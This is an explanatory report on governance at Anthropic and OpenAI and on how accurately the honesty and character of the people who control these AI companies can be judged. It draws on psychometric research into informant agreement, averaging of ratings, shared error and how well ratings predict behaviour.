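# How reliably the character of people who control powerful AI can be assessed

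## What is being assessed, and why people ask

Character assessment is the attempt to judge from evidence how honest, fair and restrained a person is likely to be. Banks, courts, employers and security services have long practised some form of it. People now ask the same question about the executives, founders and directors who control the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. There are few of them, their decisions could affect many other people, and former colleagues have questioned the honesty of some of them in public and under oath. Whether a structured assessment of them could be accurate enough to act on is mostly an empirical question, but nearly all the evidence is about people in other jobs.

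### Who decides, and who can remove them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, became a publicly traded company in November 2026, but its new shareholders have little say in running it. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document it filed in October, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Seven co-founders, through a company they own, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. They include Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president and chair.

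Lichtenberg (2026) described some odd properties of the founders' share in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. The share pays no dividends, and issuing new stock cannot dilute it. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing control. If most of them cannot agree how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the public's votes. The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three of the seven in the founders' company. Dina (2026) reported in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* that one co-founder is outside the group.

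Boards hire and fire chief executives, so the trust's directors, who have four of the seven seats, could in principle remove Dario Amodei. But *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reported that in early October, before the listing, one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive could break a tie. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the filing to mean that the founders and employees, acting together, can overrule the trust. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors. Nasdaq rules normally require independent members on that committee, but they exempt companies that a single holder controls.

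The existing trustees choose new ones. In October 2026 the four trustees were the global health executive Neil "Buddy" Shah, the think-tank head Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs, and a fifth seat was empty.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) on its restructuring also leaves the nonprofit in control. Bret Taylor chairs the Foundation's board. Its other members in mid-2026 were Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Zico Kolter, Paul Nakasone, Adebayo Ogunlesi, Nicole Seligman and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The Foundation added two heads of banks, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, in July, and Paul Christiano,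 who researches how to keep AI systems in line with human interests, in September.

That makes eleven people. Nine of them also vote on the company's board, and the other two, Kolter and Christiano, attend its meetings only as observers. So most of the people who can dismiss the company's directors are themselves directors of the company. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a group critical of the change, singled out this overlap. If directors who sit on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would mean almost nothing. Shareholders can also dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

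At OpenAI, Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision on whether a model is safe enough to release, after an internal group has assessed the risks. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, explained that a Foundation committee under Kolter can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Stokel-Walker could not establish from Anthropic's prospectus who has the last word there on releasing a dangerous model. A legal power to overrule or remove someone also may not work under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days.

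Both structures replace reliance on one person with reliance on several others, and hardly anyone can remove the people at the end of the chain. Kevin Frazier, who directs a program on AI and law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that choosing five trustees for such decisions is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals." Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thinks could protect the company's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence. Together, the two companies give these powers to about 26 founders, trustees and directors.

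### What character is, and what it is easily confused with

Character here means the lasting tendencies that affect moral conduct, such as honesty, fairness and restraint in using power. A single incident is weaker evidence of character than people usually suppose, because an honest person may lie once and a habitual liar tells the truth most of the time.

Personality is broader than character and includes traits such as sociability, anxiety and curiosity, which have little to do with whether someone hides things. Competence is also separate from character, because a brilliant engineer can mislead a board and a scrupulous one can badly misjudge a risk. Reputation is what other people believe about someone. It is evidence of character, but sometimes poor evidence, because a good press office can improve it or a single rumour ruin it.

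Policy views probably cause the most trouble in AI, where people disagree bitterly about how fast to move. If one director wants to release a model now and another wants to wait six months, their disagreement doesn't show which of them would be quicker to show the board an awkward test result. So an assessor who marks one of them down for that opinion is measuring only how much it differs from her own.

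Trustworthiness covers more than character. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), by Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman, divides it into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is having the skills that matter in the relevant domain. Benevolence is wishing the truster well, apart from any selfish motive. Integrity is holding to principles the truster finds acceptable. Character includes integrity and much of benevolence but not ability, so a leader could pass a character assessment and still lack the skills the job requires.

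This scheme is difficult to apply to someone who runs an AI company, for two reasons. Benevolence always has an object, and a chief executive can be generous to staff, loyal to investors and indifferent to everybody else. An assessment based on what staff say will mostly show how the executive treats staff. Integrity depends on whose principles count, which brings policy disagreement back into the assessment, since someone who thinks the whole enterprise reckless may find no AI executive's principles acceptable. The sensible remedy is to hold people only to principles that both sides of the policy argument accept, such as telling the truth to those who oversee them, keeping commitments and not using their office for private gain.

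Psychologists have several established ways of measuring traits related to character, all of which they treat as matters of degree. The Big Five are openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism, the broad dimensions along which people's descriptions of one another tend to vary. Honesty is not one of the five, but the HEXACO model, which Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee developed, adds a sixth dimension called Honesty-Humility. It covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed. People who score low on it flatter others to get what they want, bend rules for profit and feel entitled to special treatment. Of the standard traits, Honesty-Humility is the closest to character as this report uses the term.

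The dark traits are narcissism (grandiosity and entitlement), Machiavellianism (cold, strategic manipulation) and psychopathy (callousness and impulsiveness). Some researchers add sadism, the enjoyment of other people's pain. People who score high on these traits tend to score low on Honesty-Humility. Some writers propose screening leaders for them.

### Reliability and validity

Claims about how well such traits can be measured nearly always take the form of a correlation, a number from −1 to 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. Zero means no linear relation, and 1 means a perfect linear relation in which both rise together. In an invented example, two informants (people who know the executives) each rate the honesty of five executives from 1 to 5. Over the next two years, someone counts how many of ten specific commitments each executive keeps.

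| Executive | Informant 1 | Informant 2 | Commitments kept (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 8 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Both informants' ratings average 3. Subtracting 3 from each rating, multiplying the two results for each executive, and adding up the products gives 0 + 2 + 0 − 1 + 4 = 5. Perfect agreement would give 10, and because the two columns have the same spread, the correlation is 5/10, or 0.5. This is the single-rater reliability, the correlation to expect between the ratings of two informants picked at random. Both informants rate E the most honest, but they disagree about almost everyone else.

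Validity is how well a rating predicts the conduct it is meant to predict. The same arithmetic, using the average of 7 commitments kept, gives 0.3 for the first informant and 0.4 for the second. The first informant would have warned everyone about A, who went on to keep eight of ten commitments.

If informants' ratings and people's behavior correlate at 0.3 in a large group, and both follow a bell curve, about 60 of every 100 people rated above the median will also behave better than the median, compared with 50 by chance. At a correlation of 0.5, the figure is about 67. An insurer or a large employer can profit from a 60–40 edge over thousands of cases, but a board deciding about one chief executive can use it only once.

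Reliability limits validity, because random error in a rating weakens its correlation with the trait being rated. In the standard theory of measurement, validity cannot exceed the square root of reliability, so a single informant's ratings with a reliability of 0.5 can have a validity of at most about 0.71. High reliability does not guarantee high validity, however. Two informants who heard the same false rumour may agree and both be wrong, and their agreement will not reveal the error.

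Five cases are also far too few for a real study, and 26 are still too few. Suppose a study assessed the 26 people at Anthropic and OpenAI, then scored their conduct several years later. If the true correlation were 0.3, the study could easily produce any figure from about −0.1 to 0.6 by chance. So nobody will be able to validate an assessment of AI leaders by studying AI leaders alone. The evidence has to come from larger groups of other people, with an argument for why it applies to AI leaders.

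### The argument in six premises

The case for assessing these people rests on six claims, and the sections below test each in turn.

1. **Observers agree.** People who know a leader give similar accounts of that leader's honesty and fairness, and not only of visible things like how talkative he is.
2. **Their independent judgments can be combined.** Adding informants cancels out individual quirks and grudges. This requires that the informants have not simply borrowed their opinions from one another or from the newspapers.
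3. **The result predicts conduct.** A low score for honesty has to go with more deception later on. A match with other people's low opinions is not enough.
4. **It does so for people with great power.** Someone who runs a leading AI company faces larger temptations and fewer checks than the students and ordinary employees who fill most studies.
5. **Manipulation does not defeat it.** The people it would be most important to catch may also be the best at charming informants, choosing them or frightening them into silence.
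6. **The errors are tolerable.** Every assessment will flag some trustworthy people and pass some untrustworthy ones. The harm from both kinds of mistake has to be smaller than the harm the assessment prevents.

The argument needs all six premises, so it is weaker than it feels. A reader who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give the whole argument only about 26%. That calculation is too harsh in one respect, because most of the premises can be partly true, and how much accuracy is enough depends on the use. Evidence too weak to justify barring someone from a post may still justify a second round of questions. Founders already pick trustees, trustees pick directors and directors pick chief executives, and each of them forms some view of the candidate's character. A structured assessment has to improve on those private impressions, which is a much lower standard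 than being right every time.

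## How far observers agree, and what combining their judgments adds

The first two premises are that people who know a leader see roughly the same person, and that combining their views removes each observer's quirks. Psychologists have studied both for decades, mostly among students, friends and families, and less often among coworkers.

### How an accurate judgment comes about

The psychologist David Funder's realistic accuracy model (1995) sets out four conditions for judging a trait accurately. Two former colleagues of an executive might disagree about her honesty, for example, because one was never around when she could have gained by lying, or because the other sat through a misleading presentation and didn't notice.

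1. Relevance: the person has to do something that reflects the trait. An executive who has never had bad news for the board has given no evidence of whether she would hide it.
2. Availability: the behavior has to reach the observer. A finance director sees expense claims that an engineer never sees.
3. Detection: the observer has to notice it. Someone busy or trusting may read straight past a misleading sentence.
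4. Utilization: the observer has to interpret it correctly. A wrong figure in a board paper could be a lie, a slip or somebody else's mistake.

Failure at any step spoils the judgment, and honesty is especially difficult to judge at the availability and detection steps. Sun and Schwitzgebel (2025), in *The Prospects and Challenges of Measuring a Person's Overall Moral Goodness*, point out that to catch a lie, an observer has to know both what the truth was and that the person misrepresented it. A lack of compassion is harder to hide than dishonesty.

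In Funder's model, accuracy is also more likely with a good judge, a good target (the person being judged), a trait that is easy to observe, and good information. Researchers have learned a fair amount about traits and information but have struggled to measure how good a judge someone is, so their work offers little help to a board that hopes to find two or three shrewd judges of character to rely on.

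### How much two informants agree

*An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) uses Funder's model to organize a set of meta-analyses, which pool results from earlier studies. The first covered 114 separate samples and measured how closely two informants of the same kind, such as two friends or two colleagues, agree about the person they are rating. The figures are single-rater reliabilities. Emotional stability is the opposite of neuroticism.

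| Trait | All informants | Family | Friends | Work colleagues | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Emotional stability | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Openness | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Agreeableness | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

These numbers are low compared with those for ratings of people's abilities and job performance, which usually fall between 0.52 and 0.85. With a reliability of 0.29, if one colleague puts an executive in the more agreeable half of a large group, a second colleague will do the same about 59 times in 100. In a later study, *The Convergence of Self and Informant Reports in a Large Online Sample*, Zola, Condon and Revelle (2021) collected 1,554 reports on 921 people over the internet and found similar agreement between informants,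 from 0.29 to 0.35 on the Big Five.

Agreeableness, which covers kindness, cooperation and consideration for others, is the closest of the five traits to moral character. It is also the most evaluative, meaning that people care a great deal whether someone has it. Informants' disagreement about such a trait has two obvious possible explanations. Targets may hide their unpleasant behavior, so that informants see too little of it, or informants may judge the same behavior differently depending on how much they like the person.

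Connelly and Ones's second meta-analysis, which compared informants' ratings with targets' ratings of themselves, could partly separate a lack of evidence from differences in how observers interpret it. The correlation for agreeableness was 0.39, the lowest of the five traits. They estimated that it would rise to 0.71 if informants noticed and interpreted everything perfectly, about level with emotional stability and not far behind the rest. So evidence of agreeableness mostly does reach observers, but they interpret it differently, and how nice they think someone is depends heavily on whether they get on with that person.

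Averaging observers' judgments can remove personal differences in interpretation, which is fairly good news for assessors. This benefit may not extend to honesty, though. People are mostly rude or considerate in the open, whereas a deception only works while the victim doesn't know about it, and averaging can't recover something that none of the informants saw.

The second meta-analysis is less encouraging for assessing executives, because nearly all their informants will be colleagues. A single colleague's ratings correlated with self-ratings at 0.14 to 0.24, depending on the trait, compared with 0.37 to 0.48 for family members. Strangers, who had typically seen a short video of the person or met them briefly, reached 0.08 to 0.22. For extraversion, colleagues did barely better than strangers (0.24 against 0.22). Connelly and Ones concluded that seeing someone often helps much less than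 knowing them intimately, presumably because people confide in their spouses but not in their colleagues.

Agreeableness is an exception, with 0.23 for colleagues against 0.09 for strangers, so colleagues do seem to learn something about how a person treats others. Self-ratings are also a doubtful standard for moral traits, because a dishonest person may describe himself as honest, and a colleague who disagrees would then count as wrong. The figures for colleagues come from only 6 to 11 samples for each trait.

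### Agreement about honesty

Few studies have measured agreement about honesty itself. Helzer, Furr and colleagues (2014), in *Agreement on the perception of moral character*, asked 493 friends, relatives and coworkers to rate 173 people on 41 statements about fairness, honesty, compassion, self-restraint and general morality. Agreement between two informants was 0.24 on overall moral character and 0.35 on self-restraint, but only 0.09 on honesty, which is barely distinguishable from no agreement.

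The figure of 0.09 may not hold for other targets or informants. Of the 173 targets, 73 were students, whose informants (many of them parents) agreed at 0.08 on overall character and at zero on honesty. The figures were 0.36 and 0.17 for the 100 adults from the local community, whom executives presumably resemble more. The targets had also nominated their own informants, who gave them an average of 4.18 out of 5 for honesty. When almost everyone gets a high rating, the ratings vary little between targets, which lowers the correlations. A panel that included a few of the target's critics might do better.

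Informants also agreed somewhat more about statements that describe observable behavior than about statements that amount to praise. Asking a former colleague whether an executive corrected the record after giving the board a wrong number should therefore work better than asking whether the executive is a moral person.

Other studies are more encouraging. In *Agreement and Similarity in Self-Other Perceptions of Moral Character* (2013), Cohen, Panter and colleagues surveyed pairs of people who knew each other well, measuring Honesty-Humility and guilt proneness. Participants tended to project their own moral level onto their partner, but after allowing for that, their ratings still matched the partner's self-description moderately well. In *What is the moral person like?* (2024), Victoria Pringle and colleagues separated the view of a person's character shared by that person and their informants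 from what each sees alone. People who scored high on the shared view were more respected and gave away more in a laboratory game. The shared view therefore seems to reflect something real, although one game is slim evidence about conduct. The paper's first study used 266 undergraduates, according to PsyPost's *Moral character is shaped by self-view, reputation, and shared perceptions*.

The newest evidence comes from first meetings. In *Partners among Strangers*, Kentrou, Buczny and colleagues (2026) had 297 strangers talk in pairs, then rate one another's extraversion, Honesty-Humility and competence and say whom they would like as a partner. People generally seen as competent or extraverted were generally popular. A general reputation for honesty had no comparable effect, but participants favored the people they personally saw as honest. This suggests that early impressions of honesty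 are largely individual opinions. The study shows less about people who have worked together for five years.

Impressions peculiar to one observer also tend not to last. Kentrou and colleagues cite a 1997 study of college roommates in which the shared part of people's impressions correlated 0.93 with itself six months later, while the part peculiar to one observer correlated only 0.28. A colleague's idiosyncratic view of an executive may change considerably by the next assessment, while the group's shared view will probably stay the same.

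The first premise therefore holds, but only weakly. Two informants agree about moral character somewhat more than by chance but much less than people expect, and they may agree even less about honesty. One person's judgment of an executive's character is poor evidence on its own.

### What averaging adds

Averaging should help, and a formula more than a century old gives the amount. Think of each rating as having two parts. One is common to all informants and accounts for a share r of the variation between targets' ratings, where r is the single-rater reliability. The other is peculiar to the informant and accounts for the remaining 1 − r. Averaging k informants leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k. The reliability of the average is then the common part as a share of the total, r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges into the Spearman-Brown formula:

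R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Colleagues' ratings of a person's agreeableness correlate at 0.29. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of five such ratings has a reliability of 0.67, the average of ten 0.80, and the average of twenty 0.89. Most of the gain comes from the first few informants, and 0.80 is respectable for a psychological measure. Connelly and Ones make much the same calculation and urge researchers to use several informants.

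Judging honesty takes more informants. At the agreement of 0.17 that Helzer and colleagues found among community adults, it takes 20 informants to reach a reliability of 0.80. At the 0.09 they found in their whole sample, it takes 41, and few chief executives have 41 colleagues who know them well and are willing to discuss them.

The formula counts shared mistakes as reliability, because it measures how closely a second panel of the same kind would reproduce the first panel's average.

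Suppose, for example, that 0.19 of the 0.29 reflects the target's real character and the other 0.10 is error that all the informants share. The remaining 0.71 is still peculiar to each informant. The correlation between the average of k ratings and the truth is then the square root of 0.19 / (0.29 + 0.71/k). For ten informants, that is the square root of 0.19/0.361, or 0.73.

| Informants | Reliability of the average | Correlation with the truth, no shared error | Correlation with the truth, 0.10 shared error |
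|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.81 |

The reliability column is the same in both cases, so an assessor who looks only at agreement can't tell which of the last two columns applies. One informant puts about 64 of every 100 targets on the correct side of the median. Ten informants put about 85 there without the shared error and about 76 with it. Averaging is still well worth doing despite the shared error, but the gains nearly stop beyond ten informants, and no number of them gets past 0.81.

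The split between 0.19 and 0.10 is an assumption, but it has some support. Kenny's 2021 summary of research on consensus reports a master's thesis by Alexis Geeza, who collected 142 correlations between the impressions formed by different classes of informants (roommates, friends, coworkers and family). On average, the part of the impression common to one class correlated 0.73 with the part common to another. If two coworkers agree at 0.29, that implies about 0.21 that other kinds of informants would also recognize and 0.08 that is specific to coworkers. These figures match the assumed ones only roughly, because some of the 0.08 will be true, since people do behave differently at work, and some of the 0.21 will be error that everybody makes.

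### Where shared error comes from

Gossip is the simplest way informants can come to agree without their combined judgment becoming more accurate. If nine informants take their view of an executive from a tenth, all ten will agree perfectly, but their average will be only as accurate as the tenth's opinion. Real cases are less extreme, but colleagues do gossip, most of all about the people who have power over them. An assessor would have to ask each informant what they saw themselves and what they heard from others. This matters a good deal for the overlapping witnesses at OpenAI.

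A halo is a general good or bad impression that influences ratings of particular traits. In one experiment in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* (2025), participants rated how just, moral, reliable, honest and trustworthy a decision-maker was. The five ratings were so closely correlated that the researchers could treat them as a single scale, with an internal consistency of 0.96. People who rate a leader on five virtues may in effect be reporting a single general impression.

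The halo effect causes shared error only when informants share the same favorable impression of the target. Helzer and colleagues checked for this by asking informants how much they liked the target and removing the effect statistically. Agreement rose from 0.24 to 0.28 on overall character and from 0.09 to 0.14 on honesty, so shared liking had not created it. This is only partly reassuring, because the targets were ordinary people whose friends had no common reason to overrate them. Employees who have become rich through their company have a strong shared reason to overrate its leader.

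Stereotypes produce agreement between people who know almost nothing about the target. In Connelly and Ones's figures, agreement between two strangers about someone's agreeableness is 0.27, nearly as high as between two colleagues, yet a stranger's rating correlates only 0.09 with the target's self-rating. Some of the strangers' agreement comes from having watched the same few minutes of behavior, and some from common assumptions about what a kind person looks and sounds like. Those assumptions are somewhat accurate, since Kenny (2021) puts the correlation between the stereotype and the person's actual personality at about 0.36.

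Disputes create a more dangerous version of the same problem. After a fight over strategy, people on the losing side may all think the winner untrustworthy, while those on the winning side may all think her principled. Research on the self-interest bias, the tendency to think better of people whose decisions benefit oneself, makes this plausible, but there is much less direct evidence from boardroom factions. Sun and Schwitzgebel add that friends and couples tend to resemble each other, so someone with low standards may have informants with equally low standards, who honestly see nothing to complain about.

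The best-documented source is the choice of informants. In most studies, as in most job applications, the target picks them. Leising, Erbs and Fritz (2010), in *The letter of recommendation effect in informant ratings of personality*, tested the effect of this by asking 90 people to name somebody they disliked, and then asking those disliked people to nominate informants. The nominated informants liked the targets very much and described them very positively. Their descriptions also closely resembled the way the average person describes himself, so they contained little information about the particular target.

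In another study of 403 people, Leising and colleagues found that informants also describe the people they like as more similar to one another. A panel of friends therefore makes it harder to tell an honest executive from a dishonest one. An assessor could correct for uniformly generous ratings by subtracting the same amount from every score, but that would not restore the differences between people.

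Knowing a target better didn't make informants agree more, but it did make them more willing to say negative things. There were also signs that informants who liked the target less were more accurate. The ideal informant would know the executive well and not be especially fond of her, but few such people exist because, as Sun and Schwitzgebel note, familiarity and liking usually go together.

*Self–Other Agreement in Personality Reports* pooled 152 samples and found that informants rate people about as favorably as those people rate themselves, and that only strangers are noticeably harsher. This could mean that people are modest about themselves, or equally that their friends are as generous to them as they are to themselves. The averages alone aren't enough to tell which.

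Leising and colleagues recommend choosing referees without regard to the target's preferences. This removes most of the problem, but people who think badly of an executive may still decline to take part because they fear that their answers will get back to her or feel that it is mean to tell on someone. If an assessor invites twenty people and only the eleven friendliest to her respond, the sample is again biased in her favor. The number of refusals, and who refused, is therefore part of the evidence.

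### What long acquaintance changes

People who have known an executive for ten years agree about her only a little more than people who have just met her. Kenny's PERSON model explains why, and shows when agreement is misleading.

The model treats an impression as an average of reactions to separate acts, plus a reaction to the target's appearance that counts for less as the acts accumulate. Each letter of the name stands for a source of variation:

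- P, personality: what different observers of different acts would all pick up. The model treats this as the truth.
- E, error: one observer's passing reaction to one act.
- R, residual: one observer's private reaction to the target's appearance.
- S, stereotype: the reaction to appearance that observers share.
- O, opinion: one observer's lasting private view of the target.
- N, norm: the shared reading of one particular act, over and above what it reflects about the person.

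Kenny's standard values for these variances are 1 for P, 20 for E, 16 for R, 4 for S, 1.5 for O and 6 for N. When two people first see a target, they can judge only by appearance, and their agreement is S/(S + R) = 4/20 = 0.20. After a very long acquaintance, appearance no longer affects their judgments, the reactions to single acts have averaged out, and agreement is P/(P + O) = 1/2.5 = 0.40. Agreement is already 0.35 after 26 acts, so most of the rise comes early.

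So agreement rises early and then levels off, while its basis shifts entirely from stereotype to personality. Two people who have met a chief executive twice may agree almost as well as two who have worked with her for a decade, but only the second pair's agreement is worth much as evidence of her personality. Kenny's model also includes a term for informants who influence each other by talking about the person they are judging.

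Because N is large, a panel whose members agree less can be more accurate. Suppose ten informants have each seen ten acts that bear on an executive's honesty, and that appearance and gossip don't affect their judgments. If they all saw the same ten acts, Kenny's standard values imply that agreement between any two of them is 0.31 and that the average of all ten judgments correlates 0.72 with the truth. If each saw a different ten, agreement between any two is only 0.20, but the average correlates 0.84 with the truth.

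This effect shrinks as the number of acts grows. It hardly matters for talkativeness, which colleagues observe every day, but it may matter a lot for honesty under pressure, because an executive faces a limited number of situations in which a serious lie would help, and the same handful of colleagues may witness all of them. A single dramatic act that everybody remembers can produce a confident consensus.

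In *Determinants of Consensus in Person Judgments* (2024), psychologists filmed 200 people in several standard situations and varied which situations each observer watched. Observers agreed more when they had watched the same situations, and also when they had watched more situations overall. Watching the same situations had a moderate effect, and it mattered most when observers had little information or the behavior varied from one situation to the next.

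### Drawing informants from separate groups

If informants from one group share errors, it helps to use several groups whose errors are unrelated. In the earlier case, with 0.19 of truth, 0.10 of shared error and 0.71 of individual error, averaging ten informants drawn equally from m such groups divides the individual error by ten and the shared error by m. Two groups of five raise the correlation with the truth from 0.73 to 0.78, which is better than twenty informants from a single group. Five groups of two raise it to 0.82, slightly better than an unlimited number from a single group.

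Choosing informants from separate periods and factions improves the assessment without adding interviews. For an executive, the assessor would talk to people who worked with her in different years and at different companies, people on both sides of any major quarrel, and subordinates, board members and business partners. Informants from different periods saw different acts and had less chance to compare notes, and those from rival factions have motives to exaggerate in opposite directions. Sun and Schwitzgebel likewise favor several informants in different roles, provided that an assessor who compares two people uses the same mix for both. Otherwise the comparison might only show that one executive's panel had more ex-employees on it.

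The groups have to be independent of each other. Former employees who all left over the same dispute and stayed friends count as one group, even if they now work for different companies.

Averaging across groups can mislead because it assumes that a person has one true level of honesty and that the groups differ only in their mistakes. An executive might be scrupulous with investors but deceive her own staff, and the average would then describe her as fairly honest, which would be wrong about how she treats either group. When factions disagree, the truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between them, since one side may have left because it saw something the other did not. When groups disagree sharply, an assessor should find out what each of them witnessed before combining their ratings.

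## When observers' judgments predict behaviour

The third premise is that ratings of character predict conduct. Ten colleagues may agree that an executive is honest, but she may still mislead her board next year. Psychologists argued for decades about whether any rating could predict conduct, because people's behaviour varies so much between situations.

### The person and the situation

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal with little apparent risk of getting caught. The children marked their own test papers, for example, or reported their own scores in athletic contests. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), Hartshorne and May reported that a child who cheated in one setting was only slightly more likely to cheat in another. The correlations between different kinds of test averaged about 0.2. They concluded that honesty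 is mostly a collection of habits specific to particular situations.

Walter Mischel made a similar argument about personality in general in *Personality and Assessment* (1968). Trait measures seldom correlated above 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. If traits predict behaviour no better than that, a board that wants to know whether its chief executive will report an embarrassing safety test result should look at the pressures on her and mostly ignore her reputation.

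Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that psychologists had been trying to predict single acts, which are about as informative as single exam questions. He had students record their feelings and behaviour every day for about a month. One day's records rarely correlated above 0.3 with another's, but the average of the odd-numbered days often correlated above 0.8 with the average of the even-numbered days.

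The Spearman-Brown formula applies to acts as well as informants. If any two tests of honesty correlate at 0.2, the average of ten such tests has a reliability of 0.71. Hartshorne and May's result is therefore compatible with a real trait of honesty that each test measured badly.

The same arithmetic limits how well anyone can predict a single act. A person's general level of honesty would correlate 0.45 (the square root of 0.2) with a single act, so even an assessor who knew her character perfectly could not predict the act more accurately than that. The last column below replaces the perfect assessor with the ten-informant panel from the previous section, whose average correlated 0.73 with the truth.

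| Acts to predict | Perfect knowledge of character | Ten informants with some shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.33 |
| 5 (average) | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| 10 (average) | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| 50 (average) | 0.96 | 0.70 |

Mischel's limit of 0.3 is about what a good panel should achieve on a single act. A panel's judgment is therefore a weak guide to one decisive choice, such as whether a chief executive hides a dangerous result from her directors. A panel could predict fairly well whether she generally gives the board accurate figures over several years, because that depends on dozens of acts.

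Epstein's reply leaves a question open, because averaging over days is different from averaging over situations. Mischel and Philip Peake (1982) found that students' conscientious behavior was fairly stable over time within one kind of situation but barely consistent across kinds. A student who always kept lecture notes in order might hand in every essay late. Mischel later argued that people have stable patterns of the form "if this happens, she does that." An assessor who accepts this should ask informants how the executive behaved in past situations most like the one that matters, such as a time when she had bad news and a deadline, and put less weight on how she behaves in general.

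Character also affects behaviour more in some situations than in others. *The Person-Situation Debate Revisited* (2014) found that personality predicted job performance better where the work was unstructured and employees had discretion over decisions. Running a company is among the least structured kinds of work.

### What observers' ratings have predicted

In their third meta-analysis, Connelly and Ones compared how well a single observer's ratings and people's self-ratings predict outcomes. They excluded studies in which the same supervisor rated both an employee's personality and performance, since a supervisor who likes someone will tend to rate both highly.

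Observers' ratings predicted academic achievement much better than self-ratings did. A single observer's rating of conscientiousness had a validity of 0.41, compared with 0.25 and 0.18 for self-ratings in two earlier meta-analyses. Agreeableness had almost no connection with grades, whoever did the rating. This is somewhat reassuring, because if ratings of every trait predicted grades, they would look like a general good impression of the person.

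For job performance, the figures were lower:

| Trait | One observer | Self-rating | Unlimited observers (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| Openness | 0.22 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Emotional stability | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| Agreeableness | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Extraversion | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

All these figures are adjusted upward for errors in measuring performance. Without that adjustment, observers' ratings of agreeableness correlate with performance at 0.13. The observer figures also come from only six or seven samples and fewer than 1,200 people, whereas the self-rating figures come from tens of thousands of people.

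The last column assumes perfect averaging, which would require unlimited observers. By the formula from the previous section, averaging ten colleagues' ratings would raise the validity of agreeableness ratings from 0.17 to about 0.28, most of the way to the maximum. Adding a self-rating helps much less. For conscientiousness, combining one with a single observer's rating raises validity from 0.29 to 0.31.

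Oh, Wang and Mount (2011), in *Validity of Observer Ratings of the Five-Factor Model of Personality Traits*, reached much the same conclusion from a separate meta-analysis. Observers' ratings of all five traits predicted overall performance. Adding them to self-ratings improved the prediction, but the reverse was not true. According to the University of Iowa (2013), the analysis covered 15 studies, and observers' ratings were about twice as valid as self-ratings. Mount warned that many employers give only minimal references.

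Job performance in these studies usually means a supervisor's opinion. An employee's reputation in the office could influence both that opinion and her coworkers' ratings of her personality, so the two could correlate even if the coworkers' ratings were inaccurate. Leaving out studies in which one person gave both ratings does not fully solve this problem. Connelly and Ones cite a study of 97 people that partly addresses it. Ratings by friends outside the workplace predicted job performance considerably better than self-ratings and about as well as colleagues' ratings usually do. Those friends presumably knew less about the person's reputation at work.

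Kolar, Funder and Colvin (1996) compared personality ratings with coders' descriptions of how people behaved in a laboratory. *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, by Vazire and Mehl, reports that informants' ratings had an average correlation of 0.44 with the behavior, compared with 0.28 for people's ratings of themselves.

Laboratories are unusual settings, so Vazire and Mehl (2008) recorded 80 students in their daily lives. Each student carried a pocket recorder that switched on for 30 seconds every 12.5 minutes over four days, yielding about 300 usable recordings per student. Research assistants listened for behaviours such as talking on the phone, laughing and watching television. The students had already rated how often they did each of these things, and up to three friends, parents or partners had rated each student in the same way.

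The informants' combined ratings and the students' ratings of themselves each correlated 0.26 with the recordings, averaged over 20 behaviors. A single friend's ratings correlated 0.23. Yet the 61 people in a companion survey expected people to judge themselves more accurately than others could on nearly every behavior on the list.

Informants predicted who went to class better than the students themselves did (0.33 against 0.07), but they could not predict who argued a lot (−0.05 against 0.28). Arguing appeared in only about 0.2% of the recordings, so four days gave a poor sample of it. Dishonesty would be even harder to detect this way, because the recordings could show that someone was talking but not whether what they said was true. Vazire and Mehl note that the method also missed broader acts such as helping others or showing respect.

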